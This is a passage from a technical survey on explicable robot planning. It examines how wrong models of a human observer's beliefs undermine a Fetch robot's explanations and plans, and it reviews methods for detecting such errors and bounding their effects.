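| What the observer believes | Number of models | Fetch's plan before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving requires neither a tucked arm nor a lowered torso | 2 | Tucking looks pointless | The plan makes sense |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking doesn't lower it | 2 | The plan looks impossible | It still looks impossible |
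| Any other combination | 4 | The plan makes sense | It still makes sense |

The message helps in two cases, fails in two and is unnecessary in four. A planner can prove that the message is the smallest sufficient explanation, but only for the observer it has assumed. Minimal explanations are especially likely to fail when that assumption is wrong, because they leave out whatever the planner assumes the observer already knows. The longer explanation, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it, would work in all eight cases.

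An observer for whom the explanation fails might press the emergency stop during a safe plan because she thinks Fetch is about to drive with its torso raised. She has reason to worry about that. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the consequences of a mistaken action model with a photograph of a Fetch whose head broke in an accident.

### Telling people what they already know

A single unnecessary explanation is usually harmless, but Chakraborti and colleagues warn that too much irrelevant information can increase a listener's mental workload and make her lose track of the situation. That matters for a commander who is also coordinating people and other robots. An operator who has worked with Fetch for years might take a reminder about its arm as a comment on her competence. She might also wonder whether the reminder means something is wrong with the arm.

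People seem to leave out some of this surplus without being told to. In the study where participants played the robot, some explanations omitted facts that a teammate could learn by watching. If her map shows a passage as blocked and she sees the robot drive through it, she can correct the map herself. A robot whose estimate of her beliefs doesn't include this inference would explain something she has just seen.

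This kind of error partly corrects itself. Once the observer has heard about the arm, she knows about it, so the robot's record of her beliefs is right on that point. The opposite error can last much longer. If the robot wrongly assumes she knows that tucking lowers the torso, it has no reason to tell her, so its explanations will never correct the error.

### When silence looks like agreement

If the observer who needed to hear about the torso listens to the explanation about the arm and says nothing, Fetch's software could record that she now accepts the plan. She may instead be busy or polite, or have decided that asking again is pointless.

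With some invented numbers, suppose Fetch gives its explanation a 50% chance of having worked. A satisfied observer stays silent 95% of the time and a puzzled one 60% of the time. Silence then raises the probability that the explanation worked only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 0.61$$

If Fetch tucks its arm five times without hearing an objection, and treats each silence as independent evidence, the probability rises to 91%. But if she rarely objects, the later silences add almost nothing to the first, and the robot would become confident by counting the same trait five times.

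If Fetch's planner then treats the arm explanation as a success, it may infer that she had been unaware of the arm requirement and base its next explanations on that mistake. Even explicit agreement doesn't guarantee that the person's model is complete. In Ho and Tran's BlocksWorld dialogue, the person accepted the plan while her model still lacked a precondition.

Tang and colleagues argued in 2024 that explanations based on an inaccurate human model can reduce people's trust in and engagement with a system. If that is right, the robot loses evidence it needs to fix its model, since people who have stopped engaging are unlikely to correct the robot.

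### Doing the expected thing when it is dangerous

Conforming to a person's expectations can also do harm when the robot's estimate of her beliefs is right, because those beliefs may be wrong and lead her to expect something dangerous. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) describes safety as an unresolved problem for explicable planning for this reason, and proposes letting a designer set a safety bound.

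Kulkarni and colleagues say that the human model can serve at best as "a guide, and not an oracle", because its plans may be impossible for the robot or far too costly. Searching only among plans that the robot can carry out removes the impossible ones but not necessarily the dangerous ones, because a planner may treat danger as just another cost.

This can happen with Fetch. In the usual model, the robot's arm must be tucked before it moves, so no valid plan leaves the arm out. Suppose the designers had instead let it drive with the arm out, with a 5% chance of tipping over, and had given tipping a cost of 40. The risk then adds an expected cost of 2. The observer sees no need to tuck the arm, and the planner adds a penalty of 3 for each unit by which a plan's cost exceeds that of the best plan in her model.

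| Plan | Cost of actions | Expected cost of tipping | Penalty for surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Fetch would drive with its arm out, and tip over one time in twenty, because the human expected it to drive that way. Without the penalty for surprising her, it would have tucked its arm. If the estimate of her beliefs were wrong, and she knew about the danger, Fetch would take the same risk and also alarm her.

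A similar conflict could arise in self-driving cars. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated movements. A passenger may find this reckless because she assumes the car has no better control than she would have. A slower lane change would reassure her, but in dense traffic it could leave the car between lanes while the gap closes.

### Having the facts right and the reasoning wrong

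The robot can also know exactly which facts someone believes and still be wrong about what she concludes from them. Suppose an observer knows everything in Fetch's planning model, including that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. If she doesn't put those two facts together, she still expects a crouch.

Her model and the robot's are now identical, so model reconciliation has no differences to explain, and a planner that assumes an optimal observer predicts no surprise. She needs help inferring that a separate crouch would waste a step because the tuck has already lowered the torso. A robot that noticed her surprise could also mistake it for a sign that she is missing a fact, since someone who didn't know that tucking lowers the torso would expect a crouch too.

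In Chakraborti and colleagues' study of participants as explainers, some participants helped their teammate with the inference by comparing the cost of their route with the alternatives, as well as correcting the teammate's map. Such comparisons might also have reduced the number of questions that participants playing the commander asked about routes that were already optimal on their maps. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that planners should weigh the effort of checking a plan as well as the length of the explanation.

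### Summaries for the wrong kind of reader

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested directly what happens when software is wrong about how people reason. A policy summary is a small set of examples showing what an agent does in different situations, from which people should be able to predict what it will do elsewhere. The best examples depend on how people generalize, and the researchers considered two possibilities:

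- a person who infers rewards works out what the agent is trying to achieve and then how it would pursue that aim in a new situation;
- a person who imitates looks for a similar example and assumes the agent will do the same again.

They built summaries for each kind of reader and gave both to simulated readers of both kinds and to 147 people recruited online. One task was to predict which drugs an agent would give a simulated HIV patient, based on six biomarkers. The other was to predict how an agent would move across a grid of colored tiles. People chose among four treatments in the first task and five moves in the second, so guessing would be right 25% and 20% of the time, respectively. The table shows how often each group was right on nine test questions.

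| Task | Summary built for | Simulated imitators | Simulated readers who infer rewards | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Reward inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Reward inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

For simulated readers, the wrong summary was close to useless. The researchers had chosen summaries and test questions that showed this pattern to see whether people would show it too. The size of the gap is therefore not typical of all summaries.

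In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation when asked how they had made their predictions, and only one described inferring the agent's aims. The summary built for imitation gave significantly better results (p < 0.001), although the difference was about one question in nine. In the grid task, the choice of summary made no significant difference. There, 27% of participants described reward inference and 15% described imitation, while the other answers were too vague to classify.

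Matching people's reasoning may not fully explain the HIV result. The imitation summary showed separate situations, while the reward-inference summary showed short sequences, in which neighboring situations tend to be similar. The sequences may therefore have given every reader fewer distinct cases to learn from. The study also used only one summary of each kind per task, so a peculiarity of either could have affected the result.

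People also differed from both kinds of simulated reader. In the grid task, some thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colors mattered. In the HIV task, some compared the shapes of the biomarker bar charts. These habits may have limited their accuracy with well-matched summaries, but Lage and colleagues suggest that they may also have helped people cope with mismatched ones. On the grid, people did considerably better than the simulated readers with the wrong summary.

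Later work still assumes that readers reason in a particular way. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) treats choosing examples as Bayesian inference, which can represent uncertainty about what a reader has concluded. But as its title indicates, it builds on reward inference, and most people in the HIV task did not reason that way.

### How small errors affect inferred preferences

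None of these examples shows how the damage grows with the size of the error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan analyze this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but for a robot that infers what a person wants from her behavior, using a model of how people choose actions. Their results concern preferences, so they apply to beliefs about a robot only by analogy.

Let $\pi^*$ be how the person really behaves, given her rewards, and $\tilde{\pi}$ how the robot assumes she behaves. Her true reward parameters are $\theta^*$, and the robot estimates them by finding the parameters $\tilde{\theta}$ that make her recorded actions most likely under $\tilde{\pi}$. The researchers measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi^*$ and $\tilde{\pi}$, which is zero when both give her actions the same probabilities and grows as $\tilde{\pi}$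 predicts her actions less well.

They first show that, for any task with continuous actions, any recorded data and any assumed model, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose rewards the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. The constructed person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the recording. A departure at one exact action, such as turning a wheel by precisely 12 degrees, barely changes the overall divergence between the person and the model, but the robot learns only from the recorded actions.

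Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist. They show that the average damage stays within a limit if the assumed and the real behavior are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

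The average on the right covers the situations the person visits, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition means that if changing a reward makes an action less attractive, changing it further doesn't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The researchers also give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

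If the condition holds, halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the rewards. The limit may still be too loose to be of practical use. For someone with false beliefs about how actions work, the paper bounds the divergence by

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\Delta_P$ the largest error in her beliefs about any action's outcomes. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the fraction is 3,200. An error of just 0.01 in her beliefs would then allow a divergence of up to 32.

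Their experiments gave much better results than this. In one, the researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play toward this imitation, the error in the inferred rewards fell, and no small error in the model caused a large one in the rewards. But they tested only models that blended the two ways of playing, and someone building a human model from scratch could make other kinds of errors.

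Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various systematic biases and had the robot assume that everyone was noisily rational. This assumption harmed reward inference far more than the biases did when the robot knew about them. In one example, a person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid. A noisily rational person would do this only if the reward at the top were not much better. But a short-sighted person, who looks only a few steps ahead, never considers the top reward, so her choice gives no information about it. The findings are compatible with Hong and colleagues' limit, which allows large errors when the assumed behavior is far from the real behavior.

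The condition that limits the damage carries over least well to explicable planning. Small changes in a reward usually change behavior gradually, but planning models contain facts that are either true or false, so the number of wrong facts is a poor predictor of the damage. A single wrong entry about whether tucking lowers the torso can make an otherwise successful explanation useless. Yet Fetch could be wrong about ten of the observer's beliefs without any consequences if none of them affected which plan she expected.

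### The missing experiments

Experiments that deliberately give an explicable planner a wrong human model and measure people's reactions are very hard to find. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could brief participants to give them certain beliefs, then show them how a planner behaves with the right human model, with a wrong one and with none.

One reason for the gap is that most studies assume the model is already available. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) takes the human mental model as an input and leaves the question of how to obtain it to other work. Chakraborti and colleagues likewise study only known models.

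The closest evidence comes from comparisons that researchers made for other purposes. In the simulations described earlier, Favier and colleagues' older planner assumed that people notice every action, and Soni and colleagues tested a single model for every type of supervisor. Both did far worse than planners with better human models. These results show that a wrong model can make a planner perform much worse if people behave as the simulations assume. Zhang and Soh's robot wrongly predicted that real people wouldn't trust it with a knife, but there were only five of them, and the prediction was about their trust rather than the plan they expected.

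### When a rough model is better than none

A planner without a human model in effect assumes that everyone shares the robot's own model. Under that assumption, the robot's best plan would never need changing or explaining. A rough estimate of what people believe is therefore worth using, even with errors, if it leads to better decisions than that assumption does.

In the two-corridor example, suppose surprising the commander carries a penalty of 6 units, whether the robot takes what looks to her like a detour or enters a corridor she thinks is blocked.

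| The robot's choice | She thinks the short corridor is blocked | She knows it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | 10 | 16 |
| Short corridor | 13 | 7 |

If $p$ is the probability that she thinks the corridor is blocked, the long route has the lower expected cost when

$$10 + 6(1-p) < 7 + 6p$$

which means $p > 0.75$. An estimate that is right two times out of three would be better than a guess, but the robot would do better on average by ignoring it and taking the short corridor.

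A much less reliable estimate can be good enough for deciding whether to speak. If the robot takes the short corridor and says that it is clear, which adds 0.5 to the cost, the total is 7.5 whatever she believed, provided she hears the message and accepts it. Speaking is better than staying silent if there is more than about an 8% chance that she thinks the corridor is blocked. An unnecessary message adds only 0.5, while an unnecessary detour adds 3 and also surprises her.

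Some evidence from studies with people supports using rough models. In Kulkarni and colleagues' driving study, people rated plans made with a human model built from majority opinions above the lowest-cost plans. But the planner had also learned from people's judgments how much each kind of departure mattered, which may have made up for some errors in the model. In the HIV task, people with the mismatched summary were right 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The study had no group without a summary, so it can't show how much of that small advantage came from the examples.

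These averages are a poor guide where a mistake could injure someone. A model that makes Fetch less surprising on 95 drives out of 100 isn't worth having if it causes the planner to leave the arm out on the other five.

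## Detecting a wrong model and limiting its effects

The assumed human model predicts how the person will respond, so the robot can test the model by comparing its predictions with what she does. The robot can also choose plans and explanations that do little damage if the model is wrong.

### Predicting the next response

To test its model, the robot predicts the person's next response, records the prediction, and compares it with what happens. Suppose Fetch assumes that the observer thinks moving requires neither a tucked arm nor a lowered torso:

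| What Fetch observes | What it should predict | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| A judgment | She marks the tuck as unexpected | She marks the tuck as expected |
| A question | "Why not just drive?" | "Why didn't it crouch?" |
| An action, when she steers | She orders a move with the arm out | She tucks the arm first |

Fetch has to predict her response from the estimate it held before she responded. If it updated the estimate first, it would compare her response with a model already adjusted to fit that response.

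Her response helps Fetch choose between candidate models when they predict different responses, and tests the whole set when they all predict the same one. Suppose Fetch has told her that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it, which makes its plan optimal in all eight candidate models. She should then expect the tuck, though there may be, say, a 5% chance that she marks it as odd through inattention.

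If she then marks the tuck as odd three times in a row, ordinary Bayesian updating among the eight models won't change Fetch's confidence. Her marks were equally unlikely under all eight, so the models' weights, which must add up to 1, stay the same.

To learn from her marks, Fetch needs a ninth hypothesis, that none of its models fits. Suppose this hypothesis starts at 2% and gives her a 50% chance of marking the tuck as odd. After $k$ odd marks in a row, its probability is

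$$P(\text{none fits} \mid k) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.5^k}{0.02 \times 0.5^k + 0.98 \times 0.05^k}$$

| Odd marks in a row | Probability that none of the models fits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 95% |

A simpler check is to count the odd marks. If one of the eight models is right and her marks are independent, four or more odd marks in twenty drives would happen only about 1.6% of the time. But the marks may not be independent, because someone who understands the tuck and dislikes waiting for it might mark it every time. Fetch should therefore also test its predictions in other situations.

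Once the ninth hypothesis becomes likely, Fetch should stop tailoring its explanations and ask her an open question, such as "What did you expect me to do?" Yes-or-no questions about the three facts on its list can't reveal a fact that isn't on the list.

Explanation planners that include such a hypothesis about their own models are hard to find. The particle filter in Lee and colleagues' 2024 lessons comes close, because it resets when a learner's answers contradict it badly enough. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) introduces a search that checks some of its assumptions with the person. As Sreedharan and colleagues describe it in their book, the search guesses what she believes wherever the robot is unsure, until it finds an explanation that works under those guesses. The robot then asks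 her whether the guesses are right, and if they aren't, the search drops the possibilities her answers rule out and continues. This catches wrong guesses about facts on the robot's list, but not beliefs missing from it.

### One explanation for several models

A robot that can't determine which model is right can look for an explanation that works in all of them. Suppose Fetch has narrowed the possible models of an observer to two. In both, the observer doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm or that tucking it lowers the torso. The models differ on whether she thinks moving requires a lowered torso.

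| What Fetch tells her | If she thinks moving requires neither | If she thinks moving requires a lowered torso |
|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked arm | The plan makes sense | The plan looks impossible |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Tucking looks pointless | The plan makes sense |
| Both facts | The plan makes sense | The plan makes sense |

One fact is enough for either model alone, but no single fact works for both. The remaining fact, that moving requires a lowered torso, leaves the plan looking impossible in both. The safe explanation therefore includes two facts, and whichever model is right, she hears one she didn't need. Fetch could instead ask her whether moving requires a lowered torso and then state one fact, but that also takes two messages.

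Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation that works in every candidate model conformant. They define the robustness of an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ as the total probability of the models in which it works:

$$R(\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{i \,:\, \pi^* \text{ is optimal in } \mathcal{M}_i + \mathcal{E}} P(\mathcal{M}_i)$$

A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. If Fetch gives the first model a probability of 90%, an explanation with only the fact about the arm has a robustness of 0.9. Adding the second fact is worthwhile only if leaving her puzzled is more than ten times as bad as telling her one more fact.

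In the 2018 paper, the robot gives each uncertain fact its own probability and multiplies these to get the probability of a model. This treats beliefs as independent, which they often aren't. If half of Fetch's operators took a course that covered both the arm and the torso, half would know both facts and the rest would know neither. Multiplying would give each of the four combinations 25%, even though no operator would know only one of the facts.

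A conformant explanation always exists because the robot can, in the worst case, correct every difference. In the rescue example with sixteen possible models, the explanation has three facts: the robot can't use its hands, clearing rubble takes a hand, and the commander is wrong about one passage. She already knew the second fact. To avoid such redundancy, the planner can penalize facts she might already know, but sometimes every explanation includes at least one.

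### Weighting explanations by probability

The probabilities can also become part of the definition of an explanation. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* represents the human model as a list of logical statements with weights. Each possible state of the world gets a probability proportional to the exponential of the total weight of the statements true in it. To explain a statement $\varphi$, the robot offers true statements $\epsilon^+$ from its own model and identifies statements $\epsilon^-$ in the person's model as false. The pair counts as an explanation if

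$$P_h(\varphi \mid \epsilon^+) > P_h(\varphi) \quad \text{and} \quad P_h(\epsilon^+ \mid \neg\epsilon^-) > P_h(\epsilon^+)$$

The offered statements must make $\varphi$ more probable to the person, and rejecting $\epsilon^-$ must make the offered statements more probable.

The paper's example uses abstract letters, but it can be applied to Fetch. The robot wants to explain that it has to tuck its arm to move. The observer believes that Fetch has a heavy base and that a robot with a heavy base doesn't need to tuck its arm to move. Each belief has a weight of 2. She gives "Fetch has to tuck its arm" a probability of 0.5.

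- If she accepted that moving requires a tucked arm, and that Fetch therefore has to tuck, this would rise to 1.
- She gives those two statements together a probability of only 0.09, because they conflict with her rule about heavy bases.
- If she rejects the rule, their probability rises to 0.5.

The paper scores an explanation by adding the base-2 logarithms of the two improvements, here $\log_2(1/0.5) + \log_2(0.5/0.09) \approx 3.47$. It then adds a bonus based on how probable she finds $\epsilon^+$ and $\epsilon^-$. Oddly, the score in this example would be even higher if she held her rule more firmly, although she would presumably then be less willing to give it up.

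The weights can also represent two kinds of uncertainty. A probability of 0.5 could mean that an observer is half sure that Fetch has to tuck, or that the robot can't tell whether she is certain that it does or certain that it doesn't. The paper mentions both as reasons for using probabilities, but a robot might respond to them differently, because a half-sure person may need only a reminder, while someone who is certain of the opposite needs a reason to change her mind.

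The experiments measured the algorithms' computational performance, and no people judged the explanations. The researchers created human models by randomly deleting between 10% and 50% of the robot's statements, shortening the same share, and assigning weights at random. With a limit of 500 seconds, the probabilistic algorithm solved 28 of 37 planning problems when the changes were smallest and 24 when they were largest. An earlier algorithm without probabilities solved 25 and 22, respectively. On random logical formulas, the probabilistic algorithm solved fewer problems than the earlier one because finding the most probable states of the world took too long. The probabilistic algorithm guarantees a minimum probability for the statements it offers, but not the highest score. The paper leaves obtaining the weighted human model to future work.

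### Limits on conforming

When a robot changes its behavior to suit someone, a designer can limit how much it gives up. In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni and colleagues set this limit in the robot's own model. Let $V^\pi_{\mathcal{M}}(s)$ be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that model $\mathcal{M}$ predicts for policy $\pi$ from situation $s$. The planner solves

$$\max_\pi \; V^\pi_{\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{\mathcal{M}^R}(s) \ge \delta\, V^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}(s) \;\text{ for every } s$$

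where $V^*$ is the best achievable value and the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The planner looks for behavior that seems as good as possible in the person's model while keeping at least a fraction $\delta$ of the best value in the robot's. Earlier explicable planners added cost and surprise with a weight between them, which sets no such floor.

The constraint doesn't depend on the human model, so it holds however wrong that model is. With $\delta = 0.95$, the robot loses at most 5% of its expected reward by conforming to an expectation that people don't hold. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes surprise people whose expectations it has read correctly, because meeting those expectations would reduce its reward too much.

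Hanni and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a robot:

- Along a cliff, the robot can safely follow the edge, but the observer thinks it may slip and expects it to keep far away. The bounded planner takes a path in between. In one version, the best route earns 94 and the longest safe detour 90, so the researchers suggest a bound of about 90/94, or 0.957.
- In a cave with a monster, the robot's best plan collects two coins close to the monster, while the observer expects it to keep away and collect one. With $\delta = 0.90$, the robot collects both by a longer route that keeps more distance.
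- At a dining table, a user expects a real robot to put a napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water restricts its arm. The robot's best plan puts the napkin farther away. With $\delta = 0.85$, it drives around to her side and places the napkin by the plate. With $\delta = 0.80$, it moves the vase first.

The paper reports no ratings from people, and it assumes that the planner knows the human model. Exact search is also slow. On a 4-by-5 cliff grid with $\delta = 0.90$, it took about 90 minutes on a laptop to find all three best policies. A greedy search found one of them in about a second.

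A more serious weakness is the assumption that dangerous behavior earns a low reward. In the earlier example, Fetch could drive with its arm out at a total expected cost of 5, including the risk of tipping over, or tuck its arm first at a cost of 4. If finishing the task earns 20, the risky plan keeps 15/16 of the best value, about 94%, so a bound of 0.95 rules it out. If finishing earns 100, the risky plan keeps 95/96, about 99%, and the same bound allows it, although Fetch is just as likely to fall. Where people could get hurt, a designer should limit the probability of the accident directly. Hanni and colleagues leave other safety criteria to future work. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) extends safety limits on explicable behavior to robots that learn their policies.

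### Correcting a default model

A robot can also draw on more than one source for its human model. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) notes that most deployed products already contain some built-in model of what users expect. A designer could use that model to set starting probabilities, then let the robot correct them with a person's answers and judgments.

Suppose Fetch's default assigns 80% to the model in which moving requires neither condition, 15% to the one in which moving requires a lowered torso, and 5% to "none of these". Fetch asks the observer how she would get it to the next room, and she answers, "Crouch, then drive." Suppose this answer has a probability of 5% under the first hypothesis, 90% under the second and 30% under the third. Fetch then tells her that tucking lowers the torso, and she marks the next tuck as expected. The probabilities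 of that response under the three hypotheses are 10%, 95% and 50%, in the same order.

| | Moving requires neither | Moving requires a lowered torso | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| After her answer | 21% | 71% | 8% |
| After her judgment | 3% | 92% | 5% |

The default was wrong about her, but one question and one judgment corrected it. If the default had given her actual model a probability of zero, no evidence could have raised that probability.

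Parts of this process exist. Kulkarni and colleagues combined a model based on drivers' answers with judgments of the car's behavior, and Soni and colleagues' robot started with user types and used a person's labels to update the probability of each type. A robot that combines a default, questions and labels, and checks whether any of its models fits, remains a proposal. Its designers would need to measure how often people give misleading answers and labels, since the percentages above are invented. If they used labels from earlier users to set the default, they would also have to avoid counting those labels again as evidence about the current user.

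### Beliefs missing from every model

Suppose the observer thinks Fetch drops whatever it is holding when it tucks its arm. None of the eight models contains this belief, so even the explanation that works in all eight leaves her convinced the plan will fail. Sreedharan and colleagues' guarantee covers only people whose model is in the set. Fetch's vocabulary includes holding the block, so a designer could add this belief to the list. But an explanation that works for every model tends to get longer as the list grows.

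Adding models doesn't help if the robot's vocabulary can't express the belief. The observer may think that driving with a lowered torso scratches the floor, but Fetch's planning model has no fact about scratches. The methods in this section all need the person's and the robot's models to have something in common. The probabilistic framework assumes that the person and the robot share a logical language, and Safe Explicable Planning assumes that both models have the same situations and actions. Hanni and Zhang say that their measure of explicability won't work when the robot and the person draw on different sets of possible models.

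Repeated surprise could still raise the probability that none of Fetch's models fits, and a bound could limit what Fetch gives up by conforming to the wrong expectation, but neither would identify her worry about the floor. Fetch could state every fact in its planning model without addressing that worry. An engineer would have to learn about it and add floor damage to the model before Fetch could respond.
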